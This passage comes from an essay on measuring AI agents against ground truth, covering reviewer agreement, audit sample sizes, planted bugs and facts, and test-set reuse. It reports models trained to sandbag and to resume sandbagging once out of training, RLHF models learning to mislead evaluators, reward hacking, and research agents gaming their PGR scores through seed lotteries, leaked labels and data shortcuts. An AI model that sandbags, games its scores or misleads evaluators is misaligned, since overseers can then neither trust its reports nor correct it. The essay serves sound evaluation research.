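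Two measures explain the direction of the errors. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that a checker accepts, and precision is the share of the checker's acceptances that the experts call successes. Dividing one by the other shows how far the checker inflates or deflates the total:

$$\frac{\text{successes reported by the checker}}{\text{successes according to experts}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

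Across all five benchmarks, the rules had a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8%, so they counted about two thirds as many successes as the experts did. One rule rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park". The GPT-4o judge had a recall of 83.1% and a precision of 69.8%, so it counted about 19% more successes than the experts did. It sometimes accepted an agent's written reasoning when that conflicted with what was on the page.

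These calculations treat the experts as correct, but they weren't always. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), another expert rechecked 30 attempts that the original experts had called successful and judged eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

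Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 46%. Some of the difference may come from stricter guidelines rather than mistakes. But if many of the original success labels were wrong, some of the rules' rejections were correct, and the rules understated success by less than the table suggests.

### What agreement between reviewers can show

For the mobile-agent study, nine graduate students reviewed 931 attempts from six benchmarks, with two to four independent verdicts on each. Pairs of reviewers agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. If reviewers err independently and equally often, with probability *e*, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

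$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.884$$

This gives an *e* of about 0.06, so each reviewer would misjudge about one attempt in sixteen. The estimate is too low if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

High agreement can also arise by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

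Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. About 53% of the mobile attempts succeeded, so chance agreement is about 50% and κ is about 0.77. For a rare behaviour, chance agreement is higher, so the same observed agreement would give a much lower κ. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* reports 81 human labels on whether an agent had verified its own work, and 75 of them were "no". Two people who guessed at random in those proportions would agree 86% of the time. When two annotators judged this question on another sample without seeing any labels, their κ was 0.29.

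Agreement also depends on how demanding the question is. *IMProofBench* (2025) had mathematicians grade AI-written proofs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had 22 students search failed attempts, which averaged 156 steps, for the step at which the agent first made the error that ruined the attempt.

| Source | What reviewers decided | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether a computer agent completed the whole task | 89.2% to 98.6%, depending on the agent |
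| *IMProofBench* | Whether the end result of a proof is correct | 93.7% |
| *IMProofBench* | How much progress a proof makes, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Where the decisive error occurred | 40.3% |

The two students in *LongRCA Bench* chose steps more than 20 apart in 38.1% of pairs, although they already knew that the attempt had failed. Agreement also depends on the kind of task. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in customer-service conversations (κ = 0.91), but on some coding attempts all three chose different steps. Experimenters can therefore trust experts' verdicts on whether an agent succeeded more than their explanations of why it failed.

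More specific questions can help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided each task into small subgoals and asked, for every step, which subgoal it served and whether it completed that subgoal. Independent reviewers reached a κ between 0.85 and 0.99 on these questions. The labeling took more than 5,000 hours, or about 16 hours per task.

Reviewers who agree with each other can still miss the same errors. In another experiment, Rosset and colleagues had contractors judge 106 attempts by a web agent, then showed them an AI verifier's verdict and its reasons. The contractors changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but one contractor described specific errors they had missed. In one attempt, the agent was asked to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. It set all the right filters, and the contractor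 trusted the result, missing a cheaper car that was visible in the list.

### How many trajectories are enough?

Suppose an auditor reads 100 random trajectories and finds none in which the agent deleted a test file. The agent may still do this occasionally. If a violation has probability *p*, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

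$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 clean trajectories the bound is 2.95%, close to the rule of thumb 3/*n*. Turning the formula around gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Experts need to sample 299 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. *OSWorld-Pro*'s annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per trajectory. At that rate, 299 trajectories would take about 1,500 to 6,000 hours. Giving a pass or fail verdict takes less time than labelling every step, but experts looking for rare misconduct still have to read the whole trajectory.

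Estimating a success rate takes much less expert review. If experts find that 110 of the 200 sampled patches work, the estimated success rate is 55%, with a margin of about seven percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points takes 381 patches. The average reward over all 10,000 attempts is already known, so the over-reward gap of 0.35 has the same seven-point margin. That is precise enough to show that the supervisor badly overrates the agent, but not to compare two training methods whose success rates differ by three points. The margin accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes.

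An auditor who wants to find violations can look where they are most likely. Suppose a monitoring program flags 500 of the 10,000 attempts as suspicious. The auditor reads 100 flagged attempts and finds 30 violations, then reads 100 unflagged ones and finds two. Simply adding the samples gives 32 out of 200, or 16%, which is far too high because flagged attempts make up half of the sample but only 5% of the total. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to the group's true size:

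$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.034$$

The estimated overall violation rate is 3.4%, and more than half of it comes from the two violations among unflagged attempts. With so few cases, the true rate among unflagged attempts could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Targeted reading finds more examples for the developer to study, but the precision of the overall estimate still depends on how many unflagged attempts the auditor reads.

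An auditor who reads no unflagged attempts cannot recover the overall rate by weighting. METR faced a version of this problem because its maintainers mainly reviewed patches that had passed the tests. For its main result, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed. To check this, it had them review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one issue. This supports the assumption, but with such a small sample, the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%.

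Even a well-weighted estimate applies only to the set of attempts that was sampled. If training continues, the agent may develop behaviors that appear in none of the sampled trajectories, so experts have to audit a new sample.

### When the agent knows more than the expert

Experts can't provide ground truth for work they can't assess. The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organisers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. In the second round, referees often saw proofs that gave meticulous detail on the routine parts but little on the hardest step. A reviewer who checked only a few lines of such a proof would probably pick sound ones. Some proofs also cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

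Experts can also fail correct work because of gaps in their knowledge. In *IMProofBench*, a proof's second grader sometimes marked it as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied.

Reviewers therefore need a way to record that they couldn't decide. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that an OpenAI model had proved. They use the verdict "verification incomplete" where nobody has checked an argument deeply enough to call it right or wrong. They found no confirmed error in any main result, but they point out that failing to find an error doesn't verify a proof.

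The same verdict would be useful for the bug-fixing agent. If experts find that 110 of 200 patches work, 70 fail and 20 are undecided, the success rate is between 55% and 65%. Leaving out the undecided patches would give a single figure of 61% and hide the uncertainty.

A program can sometimes check the parts of an agent's work that an expert can't, though most agent tasks have no such checker. OpenAI's ten results also passed Lean, a proof checker that verifies every logical step of a formally written proof. The expert then only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, which is much easier than following the whole argument.

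Missing or damaged evidence can mislead even a competent expert. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew an objection to one proof after finding that text-extraction software had dropped a bar over a symbol. The bar marked the probability of failure, and without it the formula described the probability of success. Reviewers of agents can also fill in evidence that isn't there. One of Rosset and colleagues' contractors accepted an agent's list of services at several parcel shops because the services sounded normal, although no screenshot showed them.

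Agents trained under weak supervision are harder for experts to judge because training has rewarded work that convinces a less capable reader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The effect was much weaker in models trained on true correctness. Experts may therefore overrate a weakly supervised agent more than they overrate the ceiling run, which would inflate the agent's measured PGR. Reviewers can reduce this risk by running the code or inspecting the environment, and recording a verdict, before they read the agent's explanation.

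Comparing reviewers with one another can't reveal errors they all miss. To measure these misses, researchers can plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find. In controlled trials cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into scientific manuscripts, and training helped little. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people with AI assistance and 90 minutes per research transcript fully identified planted flaws in only 17% of cases.

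If auditors notice only one violation in four, 100 apparently clean trajectories are compatible with a violation rate of almost 12%, compared with 3% if they notice every violation. To have a 95% chance of noticing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts, they would have to read 1,197 trajectories instead of 299.

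## When can a planted answer serve as the truth?

Shenoy and colleagues could count the flaws their auditors missed because they had planted those flaws themselves. An experimenter can score an agent in the same way. The planted item may be a fact the agent has to find, a bug it has to notice, or a behaviour trained into a model. A match with the planted answer is good evidence that the agent found the item. How well this result carries over to real work depends on whether the item is as hard to find as the problems it stands in for. The best direct comparison suggests that simple planted bugs are easier to find than real ones.

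### Knowing the answer without solving the task

In one of the 15 professional tasks in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, an agent has to work out what a product costs to make from the prices of its parts. The task's maker invented the accounting rules. Overhead adds 12% at every level of assembly, a part without a price counts as 0.00, and a circular reference (a part that contains itself) gets the value −1.00. A short document states these rules, while the instructions mention only an in-house specification.

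Suppose a $100 part sits two levels down in the product. With 12% overhead added at each level, its cost is $100 × 1.12², or $125.44. An agent that adds the overhead only once gets $112.00, which will look just as reasonable to a supervisor who hasn't read the document. The maker knows that $112.00 is wrong without being any better at accounting than the agent.

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* calls this advantage construction privilege. The maker chooses the answer while building the task, so even a very capable agent can't deduce it from the instructions. Verification is also cheap, because a program can compare the agent's numbers with a reference, typically to within 0.0001, even if producing them took many steps. And verification is compositional: a task can require many named criteria at once, so it can become more complex while every failure still points to a particular criterion. If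 *v*ₖ is 1 when the agent meets criterion *k* and 0 when it doesn't, the score on a task with *K* criteria is

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Because failing any one criterion makes the score zero, an agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time passes about 60% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰). Pass rates on tasks with different numbers of criteria are therefore not directly comparable.

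To check that the tasks depended on the planted rules, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on identical instructions with and without the documents. It passed 51 of 75 attempts (68.0%) with the documents and none of 75 without them. On the product-cost task, they also tried a document with plausible but wrong rules, such as 15% overhead. The agent failed all five attempts with that document and passed all five with the correct one. These results are better evidence against leaks than a scan of the instructions for the planted values, which misses paraphrases. The researchers had automated that scan for only nine of the tasks.

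Failures are harder to interpret. An agent built on Qwen3.6-Plus had the documents but failed all five attempts at each of two tasks, one about product costs and one about risky contract clauses. The researchers then gave the same model the rules and data in an ordinary conversation, with fewer contracts for the second task. It restated every rule and reached the right answer in all 20 trials. The agent had probably failed because of problems with finding files, using tools or formatting its output.

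As *Ignorance or Incompetence?* acknowledges, a pass also shows only that an agent can apply a key that someone gave it. This overlaps with professional competence but isn't the same thing. To study weak supervision, an experimenter could give the document to the agent but not the supervisor, who would then have to reward answers for looking plausible. The researchers trained no models on their tasks, so they have no evidence of how such training would turn out.

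### Facts planted in an invented world

When questions are about the real world, the agent may also remember the answer from its training data instead of finding it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) avoids this by having GPT-5 write four small imitation internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about invented companies, court cases and technical standards. The generator also produced a list of facts for each topic, and the answer key comes from that list. An agent has to search the articles, read them and combine what they contain.

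GPT-5 was also one of the agents tested, so it might guess facts that it was inclined to invent. Shah and Ozgur therefore asked it every question four times without any search tool, and dropped the questions that it got right at least twice. This removes the easiest guesses but not all of them. If GPT-5 can guess an answer with probability *p*, the question survives with probability

$$(1-p)^4 + 4p(1-p)^3$$

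For *p* = 0.3 this is 0.65, so about two thirds of such questions would stay in the benchmark.

In half of the runs, Shah and Ozgur also planted one convincing but false article at the top of the agent's first search results and left the true articles available.

| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
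| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure current agents. The human scores are meant to show that the answers can be found. Without them, GPT-5's 18.2% could mean that the false article made the questions unanswerable. But this check is weak because it used only a small sample of questions from one of the four worlds.

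Planting a falsehood is particularly useful under weak supervision. A supervisor that checks an agent's answer by running the same search may accept the same false article and reward the agent for repeating it. Only the answer key would show that both were wrong. The experimenter also knows which false claims the article contains, so they can distinguish agents that were misled from agents that found nothing.

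A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, still did the final comparison between each answer and the key. This task was much easier than most AI judging, because the model only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing.

### Are planted bugs as hard to find as real ones?

In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People had inserted bugs into the code by hand, so the researchers could check the critic's comments against known errors. Whether success on inserted bugs carries over to natural ones depends on how similar the two are.

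*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared how often language models miss real and artificial bugs. Twelve models reviewed short pieces of code that describe digital circuits. Each model saw a specification and one piece of code, and had to call the code correct or buggy without running it. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, made by a code-writing model that was trying to meet the specification, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator or value in correct code. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 verdicts (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%).

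Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a real bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right. If so, artificial and real bugs should differ more for weakly supervised agents, because their training rewards code that looks right to a limited reader.

The 504 verdicts cover only 42 real bugs, so a few unusually hard ones could account for many of the misses. One weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, also has a lot of influence, with about 30 of the 59 misses on the benchmark's main set of 114 designs. But the difference went in the same direction for 10 of the 12 models, so it probably isn't due to a single reviewer.

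Better planting methods may narrow the difference between planted and real bugs. In *WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent planted 1,300 bugs in six real Java projects. To confirm that each was a bug, it had to fail an existing test that the original code passed. Further edits then changed the surrounding code but left the bug in place. Two language models tried to pick the more realistic bug in each of 700 pairs, which matched a planted bug with a historical one of similar size from the same projects. They chose the historical bug 51.64% and 52.14% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

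This is compatible with Mahmud's result. Qi and colleagues measured whether planted bugs look like real ones to a model given only the changed lines, whereas Mahmud measured whether reviewers catch them. Two bugs can look equally natural and still differ in how hard they are to find. The planting method also favours bugs that an existing test can expose, which developers would normally catch before release. The bugs that survive into real use are often ones no test covers.

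*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that realistic planted bugs are harder for agents to fix. A coding agent planted bugs in working machine-learning projects, in places such as data loading, model design and training. A language model rated nearly half of the bugs it assessed at 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism, and a human expert considered 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in production code. Across all the agents whose repairs were examined bug by bug, agents fixed the bugs rated 4 or 5 least often. The most realistic bugs were typically poor modelling choices that no error message would reveal. An agent's score therefore depends on how realistic the planted bugs are, and a set of mostly crude bugs will overstate its ability.

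Knowing where the bugs are can also reveal failures that a performance test misses. In projects with ten planted bugs each, Claude Opus 5.5's repaired code averaged 92% of the original bug-free code's performance, but the agent fixed all ten bugs in only three of 22 projects (13.6%). A different kind of planted bug shifted the labels by one position, which left the score on the agent's own validation data at 0.953 but reduced the score on the hidden test data to 0.017.

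### Estimating how many real bugs remain

Software testers have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones a program still contains. The method, called fault seeding or error seeding, goes back to the software engineer Harlan Mills in the early 1970s. Suppose an experimenter plants 50 bugs in a program and asks an agent to review it. The agent finds 45 of them and also 18 bugs that nobody planted. It found 90% of the planted bugs, so if it also found 90% of the real ones, the total number of real bugs is

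$$\frac{\text{real bugs found}}{\text{share of planted bugs found}} = \frac{18}{45/50} = 20$$

The estimate leaves about two real bugs undiscovered. It depends on the assumption that the agent finds real and planted bugs at the same rate, and this is the assumption that Mahmud's comparison contradicts. If the agent finds only 70% of the real bugs, the total is 18/0.70, or about 26:

| Share of real bugs found | Estimated real bugs | Still undiscovered |
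|---|---|---|
| 90%, the same as for planted bugs | 20 | 2 |
| 70% | about 26 | about 8 |

The total rises by less than a third, but the number of undiscovered bugs, which is usually what a developer cares about, roughly quadruples.

Mahmud's data show the same effect. The reviewers caught 495 of the 504 artificial bugs, or 98.2%, and 476 of the 504 real ones. If we didn't know the true number of real bugs, fault seeding would give an estimate of 476/0.982, or about 485. That is only 4% too low, but it implies that the reviewers missed about nine real bugs, when they missed 28.

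The method also assumes that all 18 unplanted findings are real. If three of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 20 to about 17. AI reviewers often raise false alarms. On Mahmud's main set, the 12 models called correct code buggy 325 times and missed a bug 59 times. Someone therefore has to confirm each unplanted finding before using it in the formula, which is work that planting was supposed to save.

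Even when both assumptions hold, 50 planted bugs give only a rough detection rate. Finding 45 of them is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 97%. Dividing the 18 real findings by those rates gives an estimated total of about 19 to 23 real bugs, before allowing for chance in the 18 findings.

### Planted behaviours

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It is hard to study in ordinary models because a low score could also mean that the model lacks the ability. Researchers therefore train models to sandbag, so they know in advance how well the models can do.

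*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 sandbagging versions of three small open models. In one design, a model learned to answer science questions correctly when a fixed password appeared in the prompt and wrongly when it didn't. Another design needed no training because the prompt told the model to answer badly. The researchers tested every version with the sandbagging switched on and with the model answering as well as it could, and the second score serves as the planted truth about the model's ability.

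With a planted answer, an experimenter has an upper reference point without a ceiling run. Suppose a model scores 70% when it tries and 20% when it sandbags, and training by a weak supervisor raises its score from 20% to 60%. The training has recovered (60 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 80%, of the hidden ability. This measure resembles PGR, but its floor is the sandbagging score instead of the supervisor's own score, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

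*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) used planted sandbagging to test weak supervisors. The researchers trained a capable model to underperform on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore its performance using only weaker models, which provided demonstrations to copy, scores for reinforcement learning, or both.

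When the supervisor was moderately weaker than the model, training the model to copy the supervisor's demonstrations recovered nearly all of its performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, copying fell short, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards closed the gap. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations almost always led to reward hacking, probably because it can only strengthen attempts the model actually makes, and a sandbagging model rarely makes a good one. Training on demonstrations first disrupted the sandbagging, which gave reinforcement learning genuine attempts to strengthen.

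This worked only if the model couldn't tell training from deployment. A model that could was able to perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards, and the supervisor would have seen only steady improvement. Even an experimenter who knew the model's true ability would have been misled if the final test had looked like training to the model. The planted truth is therefore useful only when the test resembles real use.

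Planted sandbagging may also be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model developed by itself. The researchers installed it by training, so more training may easily undo it. These experiments can't measure that difference, because the researchers trained every model in them to sandbag.

### Where the answer key misleads

An agent may find a planted bug by recognising signs that it was planted, much as models exploit shortcuts in labelled datasets. Qi and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of bugs by adding obvious oddities to the planted code. The same two judges, which had previously performed close to chance, then identified the historical bug 92.0% and 84.5% of the time. The planted bugs in *BuggyMLE* may contain a subtler sign, because the agent that planted them often added comments justifying its changes. An agent trained on many such projects could learn to look for these comments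 instead of diagnosing the code.

Shah and Ozgur's false article is always at the top of the first set of results, so an agent could avoid it by ignoring the top result. They anticipated this problem with their human participants and didn't tell participants which questions came with a false article. An experimenter can guard against this in agents by varying the false article's position and sometimes putting a true one first.

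Another simple trick is to report a bug every time, which gives an agent a perfect detection rate if every task contains a planted bug. In Mahmud's tests, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy code but also rejected 58.8% of the correct code. Mahmud could measure these false rejections because every piece of buggy code had a correct counterpart.

The agent may also be right for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked whether the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect, and 94% did. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy code and correctly explained the bug in only 41%. In another case, two models rejected code with a faulty reset but blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. A key that records only whether a bug exists counts all of these verdicts as correct. A stricter key also records where the bug is and what it does, but then a person or a model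 has to judge whether the agent's explanation matches it.

The opposite error occurs when an agent finds something true that nobody planted. Suppose a program contains five planted bugs, and the agent reports those five and two real ones. Scoring against the key would mark only five of the seven reports (71%) as correct, although all seven are correct. This can happen more often with better agents. Experimenters can have experts check the extra reports, as far as the experts are able to assess them, or score only the planted bugs and leave false alarms uncounted.

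Answer keys can also be wrong from the start. Mahmud's benchmark originally had 120 pairs of correct and buggy code. In six of them, the "buggy" code was logically equivalent to the correct code and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing. These six pairs, 5% of the benchmark, accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and removing them cut the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. All 12 models had rightly called the "buggy" code in one of these pairs correct, which suggests checking the key first when every reviewer disagrees with it.

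Mahmud's faulty keys came from bugs that the benchmark had collected from elsewhere. Planted bugs can also produce faulty keys, because a change that looks harmful may do nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore applied each planted change separately to the clean code and measured its effect. They kept the changes that did damage as bugs and listed the rest as decoys, which an agent didn't have to fix.

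Not every synthetic task has a planted answer. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained research agents on about 8,000 synthetic tasks. For tasks with checkable answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web, collected facts and turned them into conditions that a good answer should meet. GPT-5 then wrote a program to score answers against those conditions. These conditions are not true by construction, because Claude found the facts instead of inventing them. If Claude misread a page, the conditions based on it are wrong, and a check by the same model may repeat the mistake.

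The resulting agents did well on several outside benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the answer keys are accurate. Rahman and colleagues found that models can learn well from partly wrong reference answers, so a key can be good enough for training but too unreliable to serve as ground truth.

Finally, a match with the key can't show whether the agent believed its answer or guessed what the experimenter expected. An agent may think one answer is right but give another because it works out that the experimenter expects it. If the expected answer is in the key, that agent gets the same score as one that believes what it wrote.

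## What happens to a ground truth that is used repeatedly?

A ground truth becomes less reliable as researchers use its scores to make decisions, even if they never train on it. Every score carries some information about the withheld answers. A researcher who keeps the method, random seed or checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best score is partly choosing the one that happens to suit those tasks. The best score then overstates how well that choice would do on new tasks.

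### Picking the best of many equal runs

Suppose a developer trains the bug-fixing agent 20 times. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, and each produces an agent that can fix 55% of bugs of this kind. The developer runs hidden tests on the same 200 tasks for every agent. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

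The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, at about 61.6%. If the supervisor fixes 40% of the bugs and the ceiling run 70%, the developer will report a PGR of 0.72 when the true value is 0.50. More runs make the error larger, and more tasks make it smaller:

| Runs | Best score on 200 tasks | PGR | Best score on 2,000 tasks | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.50 | 55.0% | 0.50 |
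| 5 | 59.1% | 0.64 | 56.3% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 61.6% | 0.72 | 57.1% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 63.8% | 0.79 | 57.8% | 0.59 |

These figures assume that luck affects each run separately. Real runs tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes their scores more alike and the error smaller. The developer can remove the error by scoring the winner again on new tasks, where its expected score is 55%.

### When scores guide the next attempt

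The error can grow much faster if each attempt builds on the scores of earlier ones. Statisticians call this practice adaptive data analysis, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began its formal study. A test set gives a valid estimate of a model's accuracy as long as the model doesn't depend on that test set. Once researchers use a score to design the next model, that model depends on the test set, and the usual margins of error no longer apply.

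*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used pure noise to show that reusing a test set can inflate scores. The experiment had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a simple predictor. It scored over 63% on the test set, although the analyst had used that set only to check which variables looked promising.

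Someone who sees only their scores can still overfit to a ground truth that they use repeatedly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a person who submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 submissions on 4,000 questions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%, but the vote would score about 61%. On any other questions, the vote would be right only half the time.

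For *k* submissions and *n* questions, the error from picking the best submission grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, while the error from combining submissions grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. A hundredfold increase in submissions therefore multiplies the error from combining them by ten but increases the error from picking the best one much less.

### How much overfitting occurs in practice?

Ordinary research rarely goes as wrong as these examples. A later study of about a hundred competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little sign of substantial overfitting to reused test sets, although the 2014 paper had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that about 60% caused no overfitting.

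AI agents can search much longer than people, so they might overfit more to data that is repeatedly used to score them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. After each round, the agent received the model's score on a validation set, which is used to compare candidate models. Scores on a second set that the agents never used stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

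Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that good methods are simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent given only the training data and a 32-token description of a method came within 5% of the original's validation performance or beat it. A description that short can hardly encode the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. Fresh agents working from short descriptions reproduced none of these 38 results, but reproduced 58 of the other 64. Asking a fresh agent to repeat a method from a short description is therefore a useful test for this kind of overfitting.

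*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of long searches, arguing that research agents inevitably overfit if they use one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final model. Its evidence also includes agents that gamed their self-reported scores and bugs that inflated scores, so reuse is only part of the problem.

### An automated search for better weak supervision

Agents exploited their scores much more in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, published in April 2026. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one, sharing findings and code. The weak supervisor and strong student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions to a remote server as often as they liked,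 and the server returned only PGR.

After five days, or 800 hours of work across the nine agents, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

The agents also found several ways to raise PGR without improving weak supervision. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This repeats the best-of-20 error and carries each winner's luck into the next round. Repeated scores also revealed some of the withheld labels, although the server never sent the agents a label.

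Other tricks exploited patterns in the data. On mathematics problems, where the task was to judge whether an answer was correct, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. On programming problems, agents grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Some agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

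None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they detected and disqualified the affected entries. Even so, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, because the test scores had influenced the methods they were supposed to measure.

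Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. Some tricks need hardly any feedback. For example, an agent can learn the answer without submitting anything by running a program to see whether it works.

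Out-of-distribution questions, which differ systematically from the training data, also failed to expose some of the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues included such questions, using harder problems from the same collection for programming, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also scored well on them. Harder problems can contain the same shortcuts as easier ones. If one language model writes better code than another, for example, recognising its style can help on both kinds of problem.

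Better evidence came from testing two methods discovered on the chat data on mathematics and programming. Wen and colleagues allowed changes only to the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

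The 0.94 is good evidence that most of the best method's gain wasn't luck with particular chat questions. The other method's failure on programming doesn't show that its chat result was false, because a method can work properly in one setting but rely on something that another setting lacks.

Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method depends on the larger model's own judgments, and they suspect they drew these out poorly. They tested only one simple way of drawing them out, so the trial is weak evidence against the method but gives no support for using it at that scale.

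Bertran and colleagues' agents may have behaved better partly because they had fewer opportunities to cheat. They submitted trained models and never saw the validation examples, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents submitted an answer to every test question. Wen and colleagues' questions also had only two possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting through repeated scores is harder when questions have many possible answers. Nobody has compared the two designs directly, so these explanations are tentative.

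*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, closed some of these gaps. Its agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. A monitoring program later flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent tested the same model again in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky score on a repeated test.

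Honest searches have the same upward bias. Chen and colleagues point out that their best score for each fault was too high because it was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so luck could easily have moved a score by several points.

### When the tests are public

A public test can lose its value even without feedback from a scoring server, because its answers may end up in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its projects' code and release notes are online. In February 2026, OpenAI checked whether models had been trained on the answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and original fix, and varied its questions to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

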